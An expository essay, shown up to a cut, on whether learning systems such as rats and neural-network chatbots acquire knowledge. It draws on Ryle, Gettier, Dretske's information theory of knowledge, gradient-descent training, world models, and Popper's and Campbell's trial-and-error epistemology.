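# Do Learning Systems Acquire Knowledge? World Models, Representation and Behaviour

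## What it means to say that a learning system knows something

A learning system is anything whose behaviour changes as a result of what happens to it. Examples include a rat that runs the same maze every day, a child, and an artificial neural network trained on text. Whether such systems come to know anything by learning is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, and also for psychology and computer science, where researchers speak freely of what an animal or a program "knows". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared the way researchers apply the word to language models with the standard philosophical definitions, and found inconsistencies and gaps. Researchers therefore need to clarify what they mean by "know" before an experiment can help show whether a system knows something.

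In an example from the philosopher L. A. Paul, someone asks a chatbot where the Koraku-en garden is and how to get there. The chatbot answers that the garden is in Okayama, in western Japan, and gives directions from the railway station. The answer is right. The visitor leaflet of Okayama Korakuen (2024) puts the garden about 1.8 kilometres from Okayama Station, twenty-five minutes on foot. People disagree about whether the chatbot knows where the garden is. Many would readily say that a station clerk who gave the same answer knows, but others object that a guidebook also contains the right directions and nobody thinks the guidebook knows the way. Paul uses the example to separate kinds of knower. It also raises the more basic question of what would have to be true of the chatbot for it to know this at all.

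### Knowing that and knowing how

Knowing that Okayama is in Japan is knowledge of a fact, while knowing how to swim seems to be a different kind of knowledge. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous in 1949, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews the debate that followed. Ryle observed that telling a stupid player any set of truths would not make him clever. He also argued that reducing know-how to knowledge of facts leads to a regress. If people had to consider a proposition before doing anything intelligently, they could never begin, because considering a proposition is itself something they do well or badly, so they would have to consider another one first.

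Intellectualists, who think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, reply that people use what they know without considering it. Someone leaving a room, for example, turns the doorknob without thinking about doorknobs. A harder case for them is a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but still can't swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the learner does not yet grasp the proposition in a practical way, and their critics object that this answer assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain.

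The garden case involves both kinds of knowledge. "The garden is in Okayama" states a fact. Knowing "how to get there" might mean knowing more facts, about streets and trams, or being able to make the trip. A chatbot that can recite every turn may still be unable to steer a robot along the route.

### Truth, belief, justification and luck

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes the traditional analysis of propositional knowledge, under which a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

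The requirement that knowledge be true is easy to apply here. If the chatbot had wrongly sent the visitor to Tokyo, which also has a Korakuen garden, nobody would say it knew the answer.

It is harder to tell whether a chatbot believes anything, because epistemologists take belief to be something firm, close to being sure, and a chatbot can produce confident sentences even when it is wrong. One response is to deny that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford imagined Albert, who says in a history quiz that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the questions right, evidently because he once learned the dates and never forgot them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert tacitly believes it, or that he does not know it. If Radford is right, a chatbot could know something without having anything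 like conviction.

Requiring justification rules out lucky guesses. Someone who expects a coin to land tails for no reason doesn't know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is inside the subject, such as the subject's evidence. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The choice between these views matters for the chatbot, which may be unable to say where it got its directions and yet be right about Japanese gardens nearly every time.

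Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that the three conditions together are not enough. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never checked. His belief is true and justified, but he does not know it, because his reasons concern Jones and the belief is true only because of facts about Smith.

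Smith's belief rests on a false step, but adding a condition that rules out such beliefs also fails. Suppose a man in a park sees a robot dog, realistic enough to fool anyone, and believes that there is a dog in the field. Behind the robot, out of his sight, is a real dog. He has not inferred his belief from a falsehood, but it is true only by luck. Another proposal is sensitivity, which requires that the person would not have believed the proposition if it had been false. This suits learning systems rather well, because it concerns how a state depends on the world and not whether anyone could defend it in argument. If the garden had been in Kyoto, people would have written different web pages, and the chatbot would presumably have given a different answer. Still, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some epistemologists doubt that knowledge can be analysed.

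The word "know" also has a weaker sense. A teacher who asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to count those who answer "Vienna". In that sense the chatbot knows, or nearly knows, where Koraku-en is, and the people who deny it must mean something more demanding by "know".

### Information that can guide action

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language and mind, proposes that to know something is to have the information and the capacity to guide one's actions by it. This definition does not mention belief or justification. Much depends on what "information" means. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a signal carries the information that its source is a certain way only when the signal lawfully depends on the source being that way, so information cannot be false. Smith then lacks the information, because nothing in his state of mind depended on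 who would actually get the job.

The chatbot seems to do better on this half of the formula. Its answer depends on where the garden is, through the many pages written by people who had been there or had looked at a map. But the guidebook does equally well, so the chatbot's claim to knowledge depends more on whether the information guides its actions, and opinions differ about what would be enough. If the chatbot only ever states the garden's location when asked, that claim looks weak. The claim is stronger if it also books a ticket to Okayama rather than Tokyo, and warns a traveller with one free hour in Tokyo that there is no time for the visit.

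Piccinini and Hetherington set a stricter standard. On their account, knowing a fact is a kind of know-how, which consists of knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, use it to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. A guidebook plainly doesn't meet this standard, and whether the chatbot does is debatable on nearly every point.

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that correct answers may be reason enough to attribute knowledge to chatbots, but argues that chatbots do not base their conversational behaviour on this knowledge. Broersen thinks more data and more training would not help, because the fault lies in the core technique engineers use to train these systems.

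### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. The network's output depends on how the units are connected and on the weights, and training changes the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how engineers turn such a network into a chatbot in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

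Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The network receives a stretch of text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Say the text runs "Koraku-en is a garden in", the token that actually follows is "Okayama", and the network gave it a probability of 0.2. The loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

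loss = −ln P(next token | preceding tokens)

Here that comes to about 1.61. An algorithm then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed a little, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

After this adjustment, called gradient descent, the network might give "Okayama" a probability of 0.25 on the same sentence, for a loss of about 1.39. Repeating the adjustment over text that often runs to trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

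Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the kind of response the engineers want. In reinforcement learning, the network produces responses and receives a score for each. The scores may come from people's rankings of different answers or from an automatic check, such as running the network's code to see whether it works. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

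In-context learning is different in kind because it doesn't change the model's weights. If a user pastes the garden's leaflet into a conversation, the chatbot can immediately give the opening fares and the bus stop, but it loses this ability in a new conversation without the leaflet.

| Process | What the network receives | Do the weights change? | Feedback from outside the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
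| Pretraining | Text | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Prompts with desired responses | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for its own responses | Yes | Yes, from people or a checker |
| In-context learning | Material in the input | No | Only if the input includes some, such as an error message |

Pretraining also involves feedback in a sense, since each next token corrects the network's prediction. But that token is fixed by the text, whatever the network predicts, so where the text is wrong about the garden, the correction is wrong too. People's rankings do depend on what the network produces, but not always on whether it is right, since someone who has never been to Okayama may well prefer the directions that sound best.

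None of this shows that a language model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later stages of training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Broersen has to avoid the same mistake. A training technique may rule out some results, but studying trained networks can help settle whether this one rules out a link between knowledge and conduct.

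Good answers do not settle the matter either, because performance is only fallible evidence of competence, the underlying capacity. If the leaflet was among the training texts, the chatbot might give correct directions from Okayama Station but nonsense from a hotel two streets away. A failure can also mislead if its cause is incidental to the capacity being tested. Millière and Buckner recommend running controlled experiments with new material and studying the network's internal mechanisms.

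### Two senses of "world model"

Much of the argument about those mechanisms concerns whether networks contain a "world model", an ambiguous term. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers apply it to learned simulators and video generators, among other things. Zhu's own broad definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

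Zhu's notation helps to pull two things apart. At time *t* the world is in a state *s*ₜ, and an agent, which may see only part of it, takes an action *a*ₜ. The world then moves to a new state with probability

p(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A state representation is an internal encoding of the current state, *s*ₜ. In chess, it would encode where the pieces are on the board. A transition model approximates the probability above. Given a position and a move, it predicts the resulting position. Both differ from a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick an action given its goal and what it has observed so far. Some researchers, however, regard a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

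A system can have one kind of world model without the other. A program that works out the result of any legal move from any position a user types in has a transition model, but it need not keep track of a game. A network might encode the current board and choose moves from it without predicting what comes next. In the garden case, a state representation would encode where the station, the castle and the garden lie in relation to one another, while a transition model would predict where a traveller who turns the wrong way out of the station ends up. So if one researcher reads the position of every piece off a network's internal activity, and another finds that the same network cannot predict the effect of an unusual move, the first can correctly report that it has a world model and the second that it lacks one.

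### Five positions and five questions

There are five main positions on whether learning yields knowledge. The first is that learning yields knowledge by causing an inner state to guide behaviour because of what that state indicates. The second is that learning consists of proposing hypotheses and correcting them using feedback. The third, held by many cognitive scientists, is that knowledge is an internal model of the world, which a system can use for situations it has never met. The fourth is that knowledge is an ability shown in behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. The fifth is that systems trained on text do not know anything, however good their answers are.

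They part company on five questions:

- Does competent behaviour require an internal model? If it does, those who look for abilities and those who look for models will end up crediting the same systems with knowledge.
- When researchers find information inside a network, does the network use it? A state that steers nothing fails the second half of Stalnaker's formula.
- Do networks learn one coherent model, or many shortcuts that each work for a narrow range of cases?
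- Can a trained system find things out for itself, or does it only hold what people had already written down?
- Do a system's words, its choices and its internal states agree? Where they conflict, it is unclear which of them reveals what the system knows, or whether it knows anything on the point.

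## Learning as giving information a role in behaviour

Stalnaker's formula combines having information with being able to act on it, and the philosopher Fred Dretske wrote a book about each. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined what it means for a signal to carry information and argued that knowledge is belief caused by information. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can give an inner state control over an animal's behaviour because of what that state indicates, and that the state thereby comes to represent something. He wrote mainly about animals and people, but his conditions are definite enough for others to ask whether a neural network meets them.

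### What a signal carries

Dretske borrowed from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. The theory measures how much information an event generates and how much of it reaches a receiver. One throw of a fair die, for instance, reduces six equally likely possibilities to one and so generates log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6. But these are amounts, averaged over many signals. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that there is no meaningful average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married. He therefore defined the content of a single signal. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

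P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *k* stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that the tank contains petrol is 1 given the reading, and less than 1 without it.

A coincidental match between two things doesn't mean that one carries information about the other, however long the match lasts. Suppose a thermometer reads 72°F and the room next door also happens to be at 72°F. The thermometer carries information only about its own room, because it would have given the same reading whatever the temperature next door.

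Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large without carrying the information that it is both. Each might have a probability of 0.91, while the probability of both together could be as low as 0.82. Second, Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle and thought that information could not flow without it. With a threshold of 0.9, a chain of copies could lose the original information even though every link met the threshold. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking does not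 know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside Dretske's summary, the philosopher Patrick Suppes replied that almost nothing in real life meets this standard. A lawyer's office may have information about his travel plans without knowing where he is. Physicists learn from particle counters that always miss some particles and register others that were never there. Dretske had written that an attendant who consults a boiler's gauge knows the pressure, but Suppes held that the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads, because every measurement of a continuous quantity has some error. Suppes accepted the consequences described in the first two reasons, that a conclusion resting on many uncertain premises is more doubtful than any of them and that information decays as people pass it on.

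Dretske answers part of this in his summary. People call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air, because air is not the sort of thing they are counting. In the same way, he argued, anyone who asks what information an instrument's reading carries takes certain conditions as fixed, for example that the spring has not broken, and the probability is 1 relative to those conditions. This deals with malfunctions but not with Suppes's main concern, the small errors that remain when everything is in order, because nobody can identify their causes and hold them fixed. Suppes seems right about information, but the bag of balls is still a problem for anyone who says that merely probable information is enough for knowledge.

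### Knowledge as belief that information causes

Dretske restricted his definition of knowledge to what people and animals perceive. Someone knows that *s* is *F* when the information that *s* is *F* causes, or sustains, their belief that it is. For information to cause a belief, the features of the signal that carry the information must also produce the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, then knock three more times. If that pattern makes the listener believe the friend has come, the listener knows it. If any knock would have had the same effect, and somebody else could have been at the door, the listener doesn't know, even though the belief is true.

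Dretske's definition doesn't require the knower to have reasons, because he wanted it to allow that a frog or a dog could know things. Under this definition, Smith's belief in Gettier's ten-coins case isn't knowledge, since Smith reasoned from a falsehood and information can't be false. The definition also implies that a person holding one of a million lottery tickets can't know before a fair draw that it will lose.

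It is unclear how much of a signal's surroundings should count in deciding whether it gives knowledge. Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, imagines eight employees who choose one of themselves at random for an unpleasant job and send the name to their employer. The choice generates 3 bits of information. To protect Barbara, who is in poor health, they agree to write "Herman" if she is chosen. A memo that reads "Herman" therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because it could mean either of them. A quarter of memos read "Herman", so the channel delivers 2.75 bits on average. A memo that reads "Nancy" is never wrong, and in 1981 Dretske thought that an employer who received it would know Nancy had been chosen. Others reply that nobody should trust a channel that sometimes misleads, any more than they should take the word of a habitual liar who happens to be telling the truth. Dretske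 later left the question open and concluded that communication theory can be used to express a choice of this kind, but not to decide it.

The garden chatbot raises the same issue. Suppose it gives reliable directions to famous gardens but invents routes to obscure ones. Whether it knows the way to Koraku-en then depends partly on whether we count its errors about obscure gardens when judging its reliability.

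### How an indicator acquires a function

A theory that builds beliefs out of information has to explain how beliefs can be false when information is always true. Dretske explains this through learning. *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) describes how Dretske's 1988 version applies to a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that releases food when the rat presses it. The bar works only while a light is on.

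Let F be the light's being on, and M the movement of pressing the bar. A perceptual state in the rat's brain, C, occurs only when F holds, so C indicates F. At first C is not connected to M. The rat occasionally presses the bar by accident. When it does so with the light on, it gets food, and the reward strengthens the link from C to M until C regularly causes M. Training links C to M, rather than linking some other state to M, because C indicates F. From then on, C has the function of indicating F. For Dretske, a representation is an indicator with that kind of function, and a representation that also steers behaviour is a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

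The rat pressed the bar at a particular moment because the light came on and produced C, which moved the muscles. A further question is why C produces pressing and not, say, grooming. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, calls the cause of the particular movement a triggering cause, and whatever made the trigger have that effect a structuring cause. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the triggering cause is a drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is the electrician's wiring of the thermostat to the heating rather than to the washing machine. This distinction gives meaning a role in explaining behaviour. A neuroscientist may be able to trace every step from the rat's eye to its paw without mentioning what C indicates, but what C indicates is part of the reason those steps are in place.

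Error is possible because a state's function can be narrower than what the state indicates. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives the case of someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. Both animals trigger the same inner state, so it carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present. But suppose the person has learned to fetch a milking stool when in that state, and that this was useful because cows were there. The state then has the function of indicating cows. When a horse triggers it, the person still fetches the stool, and the state misrepresents the horse as a cow.

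Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should be necessary, when evolution or a designer could set up the same arrangement. The scarlet gilia is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. Dretske did not want to credit the plant with thoughts, which gave him a reason to require learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds this answer unsatisfying on its own, though he grants Dretske the requirement for the sake of argument. The philosopher Ruth Millikan instead holds that an inner state gets its function from a history of selection, with natural selection as the central case. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping blood.

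### Which of many conditions a state represents

Stich doubted that Dretske's theory could settle what the rat's internal state, C, represents. In the laboratory he describes, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and also closes switch B, connecting the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, but it equally indicates that A is closed, that B is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will bring food. Stich agrees that C does not have the function of indicating the state of the power grid, but he sees no way to choose among several of the others, because Dretske relies on an intuitive idea of function and never analyses it. The same problem arises outside the laboratory. Stich imagines a dog, Fido, who has learned to hide in the basement when he hears his master fumbling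 with the lock, because his master fumbles when drunk and also beats him then. Fido's state might represent the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

In 1983, Dretske considered whether a child who learns to recognise water has learned the concept of water or of oxygen, since the child has only ever been rewarded for responding to things that contain oxygen. He proposed testing the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The child will not respond to them, so it has become sensitive to water.

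This works less well for the rat. An experimenter could cut the wire to the food dispenser and turn on the light, and the rat would presumably press the bar. That behaviour is equally consistent with C correctly representing the light and with C mistakenly representing food as available.

A different test, based on selected function, is to find which of the correlated conditions explains why the behaviour lasted. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes an example from Nicholas Shea, who extends this approach from evolution to learning. Frogs snap at little black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were flies, or nutritious, and not because they were little and black. By this test, the rat's state concerns food and Fido's concerns the beating. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts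 Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies are small, dark flying things, biology provides no way to distinguish the two functions. Shea's test does distinguish them, because the flies' darkness did not nourish the frogs. The test is less helpful for choosing between "fly" and "nutritious object", and Williams keeps both descriptions.

Stich's last example concerns indication itself. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds that have eaten one learn to avoid them. Viceroys merely look like monarchs. The state that makes a bird turn away indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only a monarch or a viceroy where viceroys are common. Where viceroys are present but rare, there seems to be no fact about which of these the state indicates. If so, there is no fact about whether a bird that avoids a rare viceroy has made an error.

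If selected function determines what the bird's state represents, avoiding a viceroy is a mistake wherever the bird lives, because the bird learned to turn away through its encounters with monarchs. But this result depends on what happened in training, not on how reliably the state correlates with monarchs. Dretske had carried the reliability condition over from his account of information. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) also concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory.

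### Whether content does the structuring

Even if it is clear what C represents, the fact that C represents it may not explain anything. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues against Dretske that C acquires the function of indicating the light too late to explain the wiring that makes C cause pressing, because C acquires that function only once training has put the wiring in place. The wiring exists because C indicated the light during training. But smoke and tree rings also indicate things, so if Dretske says that representing is just having indicated something, almost everything represents. If he adds that the indicating must have caused the wiring, then his definition of representing already includes the explanation that "C causes pressing because it represents the light" is supposed to give.

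Dretske replied at a conference in 1991 that content is still relevant because it identifies the causally relevant features. Ludwig answers that one might as well mention those features directly. The objection is a serious problem for Dretske's project of showing that people act as they do because of what they believe, but it matters less to whether learning yields knowledge. Even on Ludwig's account, the rat ends up with a state that controls its behaviour because of the information the state carried.

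Ludwig's other objection, which matters more here, is that a single belief has no fixed effect. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Training that ties one state to one movement can't account for this. Dretske (1996), in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, made a similar point in reply to another critic. He admitted that he had not extended his account to new behaviour, but denied that it was impossible to do so, and referred to a chapter of the 1988 book. Ludwig considers the natural extension, in which training recruits a state for an open-ended role in combination with other states. He doubts that any reward could do this, because a reward affects the system only through what reaches its surface, whereas beliefs are mostly about things further away.

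### Whether gradient descent recruits internal states

The training of a neural network does something close to what Ludwig thought impossible, at least as regards combination. Consider a connection that runs from a unit inside a language model directly to the output for the token "Okayama". In the standard design, each step of gradient descent changes its weight as follows:

change = step size × activity of the unit × (1 − P(Okayama)), if "Okayama" comes next

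change = −step size × activity of the unit × P(Okayama), if it does not

With a step size of 0.1, an activity of 2 and a predicted probability of 0.2, the weight rises by 0.16 when "Okayama" follows and falls by 0.04 when something else does. If the unit is inactive, the weight doesn't change. Over many passages, the weight grows only if "Okayama" follows the unit's activity more often than the network predicted. So the correlation between the unit and the token is a cause of the wiring, as Dretske's account requires. Backpropagation, the method that computes these slopes, also computes them for earlier layers. It adjusts each weight according to how it contributed to the error, given everything else that was active at the time. Rupert counts it among the processes that can turn an indicator into a mental representation.

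Butlin reaches the same verdict by applying Dretske's conditions to AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training leads that pattern to produce the answer "panda" partly because of this correlation. Butlin takes this to suggest that the conditions are too weak, at least for agency, since AlexNet pursues no goal. He would add the condition that the system must learn to produce outputs for the sake of what they make possible later. A network trained only to predict text fails this condition, because during pretraining its outputs don't affect what it receives next. That is a reason to deny that it acts, but not obviously a reason to deny that its states represent anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the case in Millikan's terms, arguing that training is a form of artificial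 selection and that a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever reduced the loss.

Dretske himself argued in 1993 that intelligence cannot be artificial, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and an artefact's abilities come from its maker. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. The argument applies at most to programs that engineers write by hand, and it may not apply even to those. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests that a designer could load a machine with states that are not yet representations but are bound to become representations.

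A more interesting worry is that gradient descent has no existing indicators to recruit. The rat could see the light before training began, but a new network has random weights, with no useful indicators and nothing that uses them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can fix what a state represents only where an organised use for such states already exists. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise holds that a state's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. Gradient descent builds the state and its use together, but Dretske allowed for this in his example of a child who learns what a bird is, where teaching develops both the inner structure and the response. The lack of an indicator at the start therefore does not seem fatal, provided that the finished network uses the state, which it may not do even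 if a probe can read that state.

The imperfect correlations inside a network are a problem only for Dretske's strict definition, which requires a signal to raise the probability of what it indicates to 1. Gradient descent strengthens a connection whenever a unit's activity makes a correct output more likely, and few units can be expected to meet Dretske's requirement. On Suppes's view, they can still carry partial information.

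The hardest question is what the recruited states are about, and the answer depends on the feedback. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone notices, so people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A network that named Warsaw as the capital would be wrong about Poland, but pretraining would still reward it for predicting the next token correctly. Williams concludes that pretraining gives a network the task of producing probable text. It reinforces true statements only to the extent that they are probable.

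Dretske's xerox principle suggests a reply. If a web page carries information about where the garden is, and a state of the network carries information about what the page contains, then the state carries information about the garden. But words are a loose guide to things, as Williams notes, because people write so much about what is absent, imaginary or untrue. Carrying information about the garden is also not enough, since the rat's state carried information about the power grid. Training must have recruited the state because of the garden, but the correction that changed the weights depended on the text.

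Still, a system's overall task does not settle the function of each of its parts. Williams points out that a network asked to imitate someone who knows little geography might start from an accurate record of the world's capitals and then distort it. Learning would have recruited that record because matching the world was a good way of predicting text. Whether networks contain such records is an empirical question, and Williams suggests looking at cases where the facts differ from the patterns in text. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". An experimenter could change a network's internal arrangement to fit the facts better, or to fit the word statistics better, and see which change improves its predictions more.

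Later training changes the feedback. Williams argues that people who rate a model's answers reject false ones because they are false, so truth itself helps shape the model's behaviour. But raters who had not heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Raters who looked up the answer would do better, as would an automatic check, because the score would then depend on the fact itself. If engineers rewarded the garden chatbot only when travellers who followed its directions arrived at the gate, a state that tracked the garden's position would influence behaviour because of where the garden is, much as the rat's state did because of the light.

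## Learning as proposing hypotheses and correcting them

Dretske's rat had to press the bar by accident before a reward could strengthen that behaviour. On another account of learning, the accident matters as much as the reward. On this account, a learner tries things without knowing whether they will work, testing eliminates most of those that fail, and what remains is knowledge.

The psychologist Donald Campbell and the philosopher Mark Bickhard give this position its most general defence in *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003). They ask how one thing comes to fit another regularly, as an eye fits the behaviour of light or a belief fits the facts. Luck might produce a single match, but it is unlikely to produce regular ones. If something guided the process towards the match, that guidance must itself have come from luck or from earlier trial and selection.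 They conclude that every regular fit must depend on selection at some stage.

The argument covers much more than knowledge. Bickhard and Campbell apply it to gravel, which collects at the edges of a road because passing tyres keep moving the stones that lie anywhere else. Nobody would say that the gravel knows where the edges are. The argument also leaves open when the selection happened. If most of it happened during evolution, an animal might be born with guidance good enough for it to learn some things without any trials of its own.

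### Popper's scheme

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made trial and error the centre of his theory of knowledge. Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, sums up the growth of theories in four steps:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem and TT is a tentative theory that might solve it. EE is error elimination, through argument or experiment, and P₂ is the new problem that results. Suppose a lamp won't come on. Its owner guesses that the bulb has failed and replaces it, but the lamp stays dark. The new problem is why no current reaches the socket. The owner knows more than before, even though the theory was false. Popper recommends proposing several rival theories where possible and comparing how well each solves the original problem. If P₂ is only P₁ in another form, the theory has achieved little.

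Popper applies the scheme to living things as well. A species has to produce offspring. Its solution may work so well that parents and young threaten to suffocate one another, and scattering the offspring might solve this new problem. But Popper sees a great difference between animals, which perish with their false beliefs, and scientists, who put their theories into words, criticise them and "let them die in their stead" (Popper, 1968, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*).

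Popper holds that a theory remains a conjecture however many tests it passes, and that scientists need not believe a theory to work on it. A theory that survives testing is therefore not knowledge in the traditional sense of justified true belief. Popper separates subjective knowledge, which consists of dispositions to act, from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. Objective knowledge does not require a knower, so a table of logarithms printed by a computer would contain it even if nobody ever read the table. The leaflet about the Okayama garden also contains objective knowledge. Whether the garden chatbot is a knower is a question about subjective knowledge, and Popper's definition of that is close to Stalnaker's, since both concern what a system is disposed to do.

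Surviving a series of tests does not always show knowledge. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, repeat Daniel Dennett's description of a confidence trick. A swindler writes to a list of gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. The next week he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and again splits them in half. If he starts with 1,024 names, then after five weeks 32 people have seen him get five results right in a row, and some of them will pay for the sixth. Stein and Lipton use the trick to show that blind guessing looks like foresight when the failures are hidden. But the swindler knows nothing about the sixth match, because whatever made the first five predictions come true has no bearing on it. What survives the tests counts as knowledge only if it goes on producing predictions, as a theory or a habit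 does, and if it survived because its predictions were right.

### Campbell's blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 Campbell proposed that every gain in knowledge, from evolution to creative thought, comes from a process he called blind variation and selective retention. The process needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. In evolution, mutation produces the variations, the environment selects among them, and reproduction preserves the selected ones.

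The first and third requirements are in tension, because a learner has to change enough to find something better but not so much that it loses what it has already found. Bickhard and Campbell illustrate this with a salt crystal growing in a solution. If the solution is too hot, particles that land in the right place don't stay there, and at absolute zero particles would never move into place.

Trials in the world are slow and sometimes fatal, and Campbell's account of how organisms avoid them is probably his most useful idea. In what he called vicarious selection, a quicker test replaces a trial in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes the ten levels at which Campbell thought knowledge develops. A bacterium without memory moves about blindly until it meets food. A bat using echoes, or a blind man using a cane, can explore the space ahead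 without moving through it. An animal with a good memory can try out a route in thought, much as the psychologist Kenneth Craik had suggested in 1943, and an animal that learns by watching can benefit from trials made by others. In each case, what was retained from earlier trials rules out bad options before the organism tries them in the world. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* therefore describes retained knowledge as a selector.

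Such tests take less effort than real trials but are not necessarily more accurate. A traveller who misremembers Okayama may reject the right road without trying it.

Campbell at first counted every adaptation as knowledge. In a paper published after his death, he restricted the word to these substitute selectors. That rules out the gravel and also a horse's hoof, which fits the ground of the steppe but doesn't test anything for the horse.

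### Whether guesses are blind

Scientists' guesses don't look blind. As Stein and Lipton remark, an astronomer with a new conjecture usually has one about asteroids and not about steroids. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner develops this into a careful objection. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, finds three meanings of "blind" in the debate:

- Variation is random if all variants are equally likely, which is not true even of genetic mutations.
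- It is undirected if the factors that select a variant have no influence on whether it occurs. Biologists generally hold that mutations are undirected.
- It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether the variant will prove worthwhile.

Kronfeldner argues that hypotheses are directed. When the chemist August Kekulé had the idea that benzene forms a ring, his knowledge of chemistry helped to produce it, and he then used the same knowledge to judge it. In evolution, by contrast, a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful.

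One reply is that the guidance is itself a product of earlier trials. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* gives this reply, and Stein and Lipton develop it by comparison with wings. Half a wing is no use for flying, but it may have helped to trap insects, and once it existed it made a whole wing possible. In the same way, a chemist's habit of looking first at similar compounds narrows the guesses, and that habit survived because it had worked before. Kronfeldner answers that this explains where the chemist's knowledge came from but not what it does now. The tree a giraffe feeds on has no influence on which mutations giraffes undergo, whereas Kekulé's knowledge did influence which ideas he had.

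Another reply is that the mind unconsciously produces many random combinations, and only the promising ones reach awareness. There is little evidence for this. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Seifert and colleagues, who found that sudden solutions became more likely when people had reached an impasse and then came across a chance clue. A longer break from the problem did not in itself make them more likely.

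The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton once equated blind variation with random variation, and has since given that up. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, relies on something like Kronfeldner's third meaning and builds it into a formula:

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

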